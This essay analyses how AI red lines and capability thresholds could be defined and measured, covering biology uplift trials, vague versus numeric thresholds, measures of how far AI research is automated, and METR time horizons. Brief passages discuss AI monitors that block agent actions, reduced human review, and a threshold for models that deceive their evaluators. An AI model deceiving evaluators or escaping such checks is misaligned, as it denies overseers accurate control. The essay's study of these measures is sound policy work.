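The trials measured different things, so neither team made a mistake, and the gap between those things was the reason for the laboratory trial. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

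The computer trial also raises doubt about whether novices are the right people to test. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison, and that the models alone often beat the novices using them. A company that measures only how much a model helps unskilled users may therefore underestimate what a skilled user could get out of it.

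A single trial can also support two answers, depending on how the reader treats its uncertainty. Raman and colleagues say that a developer may compare a threshold with either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the threshold is a doubling, the pooled laboratory result falls below it on the average estimate of 1.4 but above it on the upper end of 2.6. They advise running a larger study in such cases. That would be demanding here, because the first one took 153 people and eight weeks.

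A red line set at "detectable" uplift would also be ambiguous, because the result can depend on which participants are counted. For growing cells, the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when all participants are included, but meets it among the 128 who remain after excluding the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, fairly describes a "positive trend" in the same data from which the paper concludes that there was no substantial increase.

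### From a trial to a yes or no

A company must decide yes or no on whether a model crosses a line, so "a positive trend" is not a sufficient answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies usually decide. Testers first compare the new model with an older one the company already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the answer is no. Otherwise they look for bottlenecks, which are skills a would-be attacker needs but the model cannot supply. If they find none, they simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model and measure the difference. In practice, companies may run these steps in parallel or in another order, and experts judge what the results mean for risk.

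On this approach, the two trials support different answers. The laboratory result suggests that practical skill was still a bottleneck in mid-2025, which supports answering no. A company that considered knowledge the main obstacle could take the computer result as support for answering yes.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The laboratory trial began the following month and found no significant difference on its main measure. The interval leaves room for a considerable effect, so this result does not show that Anthropic was wrong. But Anthropic's decision depended on its policy of taking precautions in unclear cases. A rival with the same evidence and the opposite policy could have released a similar model without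 the extra safeguards, and both companies could truthfully have said they were following a rule about significant uplift.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025), a later paper by the same five Berkeley researchers, argued that models had begun to approach the established risk thresholds and that companies had largely defined those thresholds themselves. A company that defines its own threshold chooses the wording, the test and how to interpret the result.

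### Three companies and one result

Suppose three companies promise to stop development if a model gives "substantial uplift" to AI research. The first privately takes this to mean an uplift of 1.5 times, the second 2 times and the third 5 times. They agree on a test, and it measures an uplift of 2.2 times. The first two companies stop and the third continues.

The third company may have meant 5 all along, or it may have settled on 5 the day after it saw the result. Rivals, governments and journalists cannot tell which, because the company would say and do the same things either way. If the other two companies assume bad faith, they will probably resume work, which would end the agreement over what may have been an honest difference about a word. If they assume good faith, they stay stopped while a competitor pulls ahead, and any company that wants to cheat learns that it can do so safely.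 Each company can foresee this before signing, so even one that would gladly stop if the others did has a reason to choose a loose reading from the start, in case the others do too.

If the companies had agreed on a threshold of 2 in advance, everyone would know that the third company was in breach at 2.2. It might continue anyway, but it could no longer call this a difference of interpretation. This example assumes that the companies use the same test. If each ran its own, one could get 0.8 from a laboratory trial and another 3.4 from a set of computer problems, as happened in biology, and they could still disagree about whether the agreed threshold had been crossed.

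In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Neither answer is better than the alternatives, but people can coordinate on it because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies can observe a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom.

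A limit on "substantial" uplift is like a wartime rule that allows "some gas". It marks no particular point on the scale, so nobody can expect the others to stop at the same point. For AI research, the equivalent of "no gas" would be a ban on any use of AI, which is probably out of reach. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI governance. Participants pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI and that this use grows continuously, so any limit would look arbitrary and be contentious.

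Schelling's work suggests that a limit can be arbitrary and still help companies coordinate. Two friends trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a time might both choose noon, though noon is arbitrary. Similarly, a limit of "double" has no deep justification over 1.8 or 2.3, but people can remember it and expect others to have the same figure in mind. A focal point doesn't give a company a motive to stop, however. The friends both want to meet, whereas each AI company would prefer its rivals to stop first. A clear number helps mainly because others can tell when a company has continued past the limit.

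### Rules, standards and the missing judge

Lawyers have long debated the same choice. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves someone to decide afterwards what counts as excessive. Louis Kaplow, a law professor, set out the economics in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to write because the author has to decide beforehand exactly what to forbid. Standards cost more to apply because people must predict how a judge will see their case, and the judge must then decide it. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation will arise often, while a standard suits situations that are rare and unlike one another.

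That reasoning would seem to favor standards for frontier AI if there were a court to apply them, since few new frontier models appear each year, each differs from the last, and nobody has enough experience to write a good rule easily. When a court decides that a driver's speed was excessive, its decision binds the driver, and other drivers can learn from it. After enough cases, the standard becomes fairly predictable. The three companies in the example have no court. Each interprets "substantial" for itself, and its interpretation binds nobody else, so the word may be no clearer after ten models than after one.

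Experts see the need for outside checking but have not agreed on what to check against. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that it should last as the technology changes. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold or, beyond reporting the breach, on what a company should do after exceeding one. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but does not list this among the main points of agreement. Experts apparently endorse verification more readily than the numerical thresholds that would make it simple.

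The Athens participants similarly disagreed about what would count as "material" manipulation. The Future Society recommends uplift studies to find out whether a system has crossed the line. These would compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone to determine whether AI raises the ability to manipulate "beyond an acceptable threshold". Such studies can measure the uplift, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

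### What can be said for vague wording

Precise rules have drawbacks. A concrete test can fail to track the danger it is meant to detect (the specification problem), and companies can aim to land just below a numerical threshold. If the line is a 25-point gain, a developer can stop at 24 and describe the result as safe. Many of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were concerned that conflicts of interest would distort how companies set and apply thresholds.

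Numbers also go out of date. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance partly because the best ones changed so often, and a comparison with the web of 2023 becomes less useful as the web changes. And a rule covers only the dangers its author thought of. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that gains a new way of helping with laboratory work. Such a model may deserve thorough testing even if its general scores are below those of the best models, but a rule based on those scores would miss it. A phrase like "substantial uplift" covers the new danger without redrafting.

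Some participants in the Athens meeting went further, arguing that the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence could leave some harms permanently unaddressed, because psychological damage appears late and differs from person to person. Raman and colleagues, who readily propose numbers, take a similar position on deceptive models. They advise regulators to rely mainly on a verbal threshold, that the model can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators, and offer their more precise version only as an illustration in which they have less confidence.

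These are good arguments for keeping some judgement in the system, but weaker ones for letting the companies exercise it alone. Vague wording can also be gamed, and more easily than a fixed test. A company that wants to get past a fixed test has to do something to its model, while one that wants to get past "substantial" only has to reinterpret the word. A cautious company can extend a vague line to cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but a careless one can decide that the same danger falls outside it. How much harm vagueness does therefore depends on how many parties have to act together. One careful company can manage its own models with a phrase and good judgement, but rivals who distrust one another need a line that they will all read the same way.

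### A line in the sand without a measurement

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and adds four guardrails for international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to be confident that AI is a force for good.

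Hardly anyone would object to the principle, partly because it does not define loss of control. "Control" is as open to interpretation as "explicit human approval" was in the scientists' 2024 statement. If AI agents run every experiment and a manager approves a weekly summary, the company could say that humans remain in control because the manager can stop the work. A critic could disagree because the manager no longer understands the work. The prime minister's statement contains no measure, number or test that would settle the disagreement.

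The government did have measurements. Its statement followed a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. These figures measure how fast one ability is growing, but not how much control people have over AI research or the level of AI ability at which they would lose it.

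*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned the prime minister, records him presenting the four principles as "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", so it would be unfair to judge the statement as a finished rule. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and it is easier to open discussions among that many governments with a broad principle than with a number. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Unless those standards define control and specify who determines whether a company still has it, a government and an AI company could both endorse the line and still disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

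## How much of a research engineer's work must AI do before it counts as automated?

Suppose a research engineer at an AI company worked a 40-hour week before AI tools arrived. She spent 16 hours writing code, 8 debugging, 6 running experiments, 6 choosing which experiments to try and 4 in meetings. An AI agent now writes all the code, does half the debugging and runs the experiments, and nobody checks how it runs them. She spends 5 hours a week reviewing its code, including its bug fixes. How much of her job has AI automated?

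There are at least five defensible answers, and they range from everything to nothing.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code that AI writes | 16 of 16 hours' worth | 100% |
| Share of the old hours that AI now covers | (16 + 4 + 6) ÷ 40 | 65% |
| Share of human time saved | (40 − 19) ÷ 40 | 52.5%, a speed-up of about 2.1 |
| Share of the work that no human checks | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
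| Share of output that would continue without the engineer | Nobody would choose experiments | 0% |

In the third row, the engineer still has 19 hours of work to do: 4 hours of debugging, 6 of choosing experiments, 4 of meetings and 5 of review. The same week's work used to take her 40 hours, so the speed-up is 40 ÷ 19, or about 2.1 times.

If her company had promised to stop once AI did half of a research engineer's work, it would have crossed that line on three of these measures but not on the other two. None of the companies' current thresholds includes a percentage of work, but applying "substitute for all research scientists" or "do all the work of any team" still requires being able to tell how much of the work AI can do.

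The best measure depends on its purpose. A company that wants to show how quickly it has adopted AI will probably quote the share of code, which is easy to count. An economist studying jobs would prefer the share of old hours, because it covers the whole job. For people worried about adaptation lag, time saved is the most useful measure, since it comes closest to measuring the speed of research. Those who fear that staff will lose track of what AI is doing need the unchecked share. Anyone concerned about a research loop that runs without people needs to know what would happen if the staff left.

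### Counting the code

AI companies publish the share of their code written by AI more readily than any other measure of automation. Anthropic's figure in June 2026 was over 80%. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI was writing 91.3% of its code changes by September, according to 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

In the worked example's week, AI's share of the code is 100%, although writing code was only two fifths of the job. The share also becomes uninformative once it is high. Late in 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and the average contributor was producing 2.5 times as much as in 2021–2024. By the second quarter of 2026, that had risen to 8 times. Output per contributor had more than tripled, but AI's share of the code could not even have doubled, because it was already above half.

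Counting the amount of code avoids this ceiling, but eight times the code is not eight times the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June report that gave the figure, warned that it almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out by how much. He used a standard formula from economics in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

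output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa took β to be one half, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. The result depends heavily on β. In the worked week, β is 0.4 if only writing code counts and 0.6 if debugging counts too, so eight times the code gives 2.3 or 3.5 times the research, respectively.

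The formula also assumes that researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of the other, to a moderate degree. Kwa found that changing this assumption makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated gain in output. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so to produce eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive. They would spend the freed hours on other work, and output would be about 2.75 times as high. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain per hour would explain the same eightfold rise. Output would be about three times as high.

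The bigger doubt is that a line of code may be worth less in 2026 than in 2023. In an early-2025 trial, METR found that developers wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, by its central estimate. If that held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4. One version of Kwa's estimate of research output per person, which assumes AI helps less with the most important code, would then fall to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code that nobody needs. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

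Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling. Even if he is right, the figure does not measure the speed of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

### Counting the tasks

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure covers all of AI research, including the parts that produce no code, and is the closest thing to an official figure for the share of research that is automated.

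IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026. It sorted these into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

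For August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. All three figures come from the same grading, so the automated share is 0%, about 26% or over 90%, depending on which level counts as automated. Anthropic emphasised the 26% figure, as did the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

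The steep rise since February is partly due to how the scale works. When AI improves gradually, a kind of task stays at "collaborative" for months and then moves to "led" all at once. If many kinds of task were just below the boundary in the spring, the share that AI leads could go from almost nothing to a quarter without a sudden change in Claude's abilities. Claude could also improve a lot within a level without changing the share.

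Any such index also depends on how its makers weight the tasks. In the example week, AI leads writing code and running experiments, which are two of the five activities (40%) but take 55% of the hours. Choosing experiments counts for 20% if activities are weighted equally and 15% if they are weighted by hours, though the rest of the week's work would be pointless without it.

Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge how much of the work Claude does, which could bias the result in either direction. Claude might attribute to itself work that an engineer did in her head and never wrote down, or it might miss work that agents did without leaving a clear record. People could regrade a random sample of the tasks to find out which way the result is biased. As long as Anthropic keeps the same method, the trend in Claude's share of the work should be more reliable than any single estimate of it.

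OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days earlier, uses a different measure. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Agents now account for about three quarters of the combined time (3.1 of every 4.1 days), but that doesn't mean they do three quarters of the research. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds, and a researcher who starts four agents on the same problem to see which does best adds four times as much.

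OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This fits the example week, in which the engineer still makes all the choices. The amount of text is a poor guide to planning's importance, though, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence.

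CSET's July 2025 workshop concluded that the available evidence was insufficient to measure how far AI research was automated, and that almost all of it came from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. More evidence is now available, but Anthropic counts kinds of task, OpenAI counts hours of running time and Google DeepMind counts code changes, so nobody can use these figures to rank the three companies by automation.

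### Counting what nobody checks

Alongside the 91.3%, Google DeepMind reported that only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code were "fully autonomous". According to 凤凰网, the other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds or rewrite important parts by hand.

The definition of "fully autonomous" is fairly loose, since it covers any change for which people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. An engineer could explain what she wanted, look at the result and ask for a correction, and the change would still count as autonomous. The definition also covers only how much people steered the AI while it worked, so someone may well have reviewed an autonomous change before it went in. For both reasons, the share of changes that no human looked at is probably below 12%. The measure also ignores the size of requests, so fixing a typo counts as much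 as rebuilding a training system.

OpenAI's data suggest the same. Its agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but when they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had still intervened at least once in over half of cases in the previous six months.

AI may still have sped up research substantially. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is compatible with people steering 88% of the changes, just as the engineer in the example week doubles her speed while AI does only 15% of the work unchecked.

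The unchecked share is flawed as a capability threshold because the company can change it without changing the model. If the engineer stops reviewing code, her week falls from 19 hours to 14, her speed-up rises from 2.1 to 2.9, and the unchecked share jumps from 15% to 65%, even though the AI is no more capable. A company could also stay under a limit by having someone glance at each change for a few seconds. The measure therefore suits a rule about how companies use AI better than a rule about what AI can do.

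Companies have reason to cut back on review because it takes up so much of the remaining time, 5 of the 19 hours in the example week. At Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI may also do the checking. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems examines what agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. A limit on unchecked work would have to specify whether automated monitoring counts as a check. If it does, very little of this work goes unchecked, but if only human review counts, almost all of these actions go unchecked unless a person later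 reviews the resulting code.

### Why the denominator moves

AI does 65% of the engineer's work if the share is measured against her old week. But she won't go home after the remaining 19 hours. If she fills 40 hours with the same mixture of work, she will spend about 12.6 of them choosing experiments, 10.5 reviewing code, 8.4 debugging and 8.4 in meetings. AI's share of this new week is zero, because the tasks it does are no longer part of her job.

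OpenAI expects that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Researchers surveyed each year about how much of their current work AI could do might therefore give the same answer for years, even if AI were taking over one activity after another.

Low-value tasks, by contrast, raise AI's share of the work. Suppose the agent also builds dashboards and small tools that would have taken the engineer 40 hours by hand, and she spends one hour asking for them. AI now does 66 of 80 hours' worth of work, or 82.5%, up from 65%. Because she got all 80 hours' worth done in 20 hours, her speed-up seems to have risen from 2.1 to 4. But she never built such tools before because they weren't worth the time. If they are worth as much to the project as two hours of her ordinary work, she has produced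 42 hours' worth of value in 20 hours, and her true speed-up is still 2.1.

There is evidence that this happens at real companies. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers spent only slightly less time on each type of task but produced considerably more. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of that extra work is valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. One of those extra experiments may turn out to be the important one, so the count should not exclude all new tasks. But nobody knows how long these tasks would have taken by hand, because they have only been done with AI.

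The entry-level job is also changing, which affects thresholds that refer to it. Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 threshold did not specify which year's entry-level researcher a model would have to replace. A recruit in 2024 would have written a good deal of code, whereas a recruit in late 2026 may spend the day directing agents. A model that can do everything the first recruit did might not be able to do the second one's job. If the definition has no date, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time the models improve.

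OpenAI avoids this with the 2024 baseline in its High threshold. A fixed date keeps the threshold from moving, but it also means measuring AI against a job that fewer and fewer people do. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because that definition is based on tasks and doesn't refer to what interns do, it stays the same when interns' work changes. It also covers less than an intern's job, because a human intern gradually learns to work without direction.

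### Felt speed and measured speed

The speed-up of 2.1 in the example week can be calculated because the hours are known exactly. Companies seldom have exact records of hours, so they ask their staff how much faster they work with AI.

In early 2025, METR tested whether developers can tell how much AI speeds up their work. It had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save time, as Fortune reported, and even after finishing they believed it had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

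That slowdown is out of date, because the tools are now much better. METR later repeated the trial and estimated that, for some of the original developers, tasks took about 18% less time with AI. According to the software company Navigara, the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the result does not rule out a small slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI presumably helps a lot on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimate. METR also had difficulty finding developers who would work without AI, which is making this kind of trial harder to run at a time when companies most want the results.

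For its next attempt, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. With the value questions, it tried to exclude the dashboard effect. One was how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as replacements.

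The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. One would expect this difference if people are using AI for many tasks that are quick but not very important. The spread among the value questions is also a problem for anyone who wants to put a line at 2 times, because the same people's median answer for the same month reached 2 with one wording and fell well short with another. METR had expected two of the questions to get roughly equal answers, but they did not.

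Several things suggest that even the value figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

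AI companies have relied on much rougher surveys than this one. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5, and again for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic's later surveys were larger, and in March 2026 the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it.

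By October, Anthropic staff polled informally on Slack estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, triple the earlier figure. They voted by adding emoji to a message, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In the worked week, even if AI did all the coding, debugging and experiments perfectly and nobody reviewed anything, the engineer would still need 6 hours to choose experiments and 4 for meetings. Her 40-hour week would still take 10 hours, so she could be at most 4 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. To be 12 times faster, she would have to finish the whole week's work, including meetings and choosing experiments, in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

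Perhaps some people at Anthropic do work like that, but most of them were probably thinking of the tasks they give to the model, or counting a lot of work that they would never have done by hand. A quick poll lets respondents decide what "faster" means, so neither answer would be dishonest. METR saw the polls for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of its team judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, much less than a factor of 12 might suggest.

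Staff polls may still help a company track a trend if it asks the same people the same question every few months. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, who may judge the gains more soberly than those who enjoy using the tools. A self-reported number has a further drawback as a threshold, because employees would know that a high answer might halt their own work.

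### Taking the humans away

All of these measures are based on what AI contributes. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) instead asks how far output would fall if the humans were removed. She proposes this removal test partly because definitions matter more as the event gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she writes, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time.

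She compares this to farming. Tractors and harvesters do most of the physical work that farm labourers did a thousand years ago, and yields would probably fall by well over 90% without them. Measured by the share of the old hours that machines have replaced, farming is almost completely automated. But if no human did any farm work, the machines would stand still and the harvest would be zero. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because the machines and the people depend on each other. Likewise, in the example of the engineer's week, output would fall by 52.5% without the AI and by 100% without the engineer.

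Cotra defines three milestones. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make progress without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up, as has happened in chess, where a human partner now reduces the number of games a computer can win on a given budget.

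Her definition of full automation lies between parity and supremacy. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the number "pretty arbitrary".

In the table below, people and AI together make 100 units of progress a year. The figures are invented, except those in the first row, which is the worked week.

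| Progress without AI | Progress without people | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 10 | 40 | Parity |
| 5 | 80 | Full automation, by the 25% definition |
| 5 | 105 | Supremacy |

Parity can be a misleading sign of danger because it only compares the loss from removing people with the loss from removing AI. Suppose researchers become so dependent on AI that they would make 2 units of progress without it, while the AI alone would make 3. That meets the definition of parity, although the AI would be nearly helpless by itself. A limit on the loss from removing people, such as Cotra's 25%, doesn't have this problem. It also withstands most of the tricks and accidents that affect the other measures. For example, adding dashboards or changing how much code a human glances at doesn't affect whether a company passes.

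No company will fire its researchers to test whether AI can replace them. Even as a thought experiment, the test must specify how long the researchers are gone. If the engineer left with twenty experiments in the queue, the agent could carry on for a week or two, and output might hardly drop until the queue ran out and the agent stopped. A company that looked only at the first few days would conclude that its research was nearly automated. Cotra thought in April 2026 that teams of agents left to run AI research would get badly stuck, and that progress would halt within weeks.

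The number of people who leave also matters. When one engineer leaves, her colleagues choose the experiments in her place, so removing people one at a time could make each of them look unnecessary. Under Cotra's definition, the entire technical staff leaves at once, which avoids this problem.

She also argued that AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. When AI first becomes able to do research alone, it will do it very badly, and nobody would hand over a research programme to a system that makes 5 units of progress when a team of humans and AI makes 100. She did not think AI had reached adequacy, but said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had, and she expected it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years.

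The figures companies published in the autumn don't settle whether she was right. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work, and OpenAI's agents did hardly any high-level planning. But both companies measured how their staff use AI, and staff keep the tasks they do better than AI. If a model could choose experiments at a tenth of a good researcher's level, staff would never let it choose any, and the statistics would count choosing experiments as a task AI does not do.

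Anthropic's current threshold for replacing its research staff is a version of the removal test. It has the same blind spot and does not specify how much progress the company could lose before the replacement counted as a failure. A company could get some direct evidence by giving agents an isolated research project for several months, without human help, and comparing their results with those of a staffed team. But if a person found the project for them, that person would already have done the one part of the engineer's work that the test depends on.

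## Can a test score mark the line?

Giving a model and human experts the same research problem and comparing the results is a more practical test than removing a company's researchers. A score from such a test is appealing as a red line because it is a number, most people understand "as good as an expert", and an outside body can repeat the test. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, warned in early 2025 that capability tests were not on track to do what companies and governments expected of them. It wanted harder and more realistic tests, on which a high score would be good evidence that a model had a dangerous ability.

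### Tasks, experts and a pass mark

Testers choose tasks that resemble the work they care about. They pay experts to do the tasks under fixed conditions, then give the model the same instructions, tools and time. Someone also has to choose the pass mark, ideally before seeing the model's results.

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, applied this method to AI research. It has seven open-ended engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 human experts. When both sides had two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Models had therefore already crossed a line at "expert level on RE-Bench" in 2024 if the comparison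 allowed two hours per task, but were far short of it if the comparison allowed 32.

METR now estimates that the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert a working week, so RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks can't do much to distinguish between them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks close to frontier work.

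### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's score on one set of tasks is a poor guide to how it would do on a harder set. METR addressed this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, perhaps because agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single one.

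METR collects tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours of work. It pays programmers to do them and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR then runs a model on all the tasks, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

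chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and β is 1. It would succeed on a third of 80-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of 10 hours or less, and 90% only on tasks of about four and a half hours or less. So the model cannot reliably do work that takes a person a 40-hour week. The 40 hours also measures how long the work takes a person, and the model may need only an hour or two.

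The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate because a model's successes and failures are most evenly mixed there. A 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures, some of which might result from badly written tasks. Whether 50% is a sensible level for a red line depends on how easily someone can recognise a good result. If a company can check each attempt automatically, three independent attempts at 50% give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, which is enough for a research programme. Extra attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one succeeded.

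The scale made it possible to compare models from different years. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

That interval was so wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of them, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

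Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more per person, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR therefore often estimates how long its longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it, as Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

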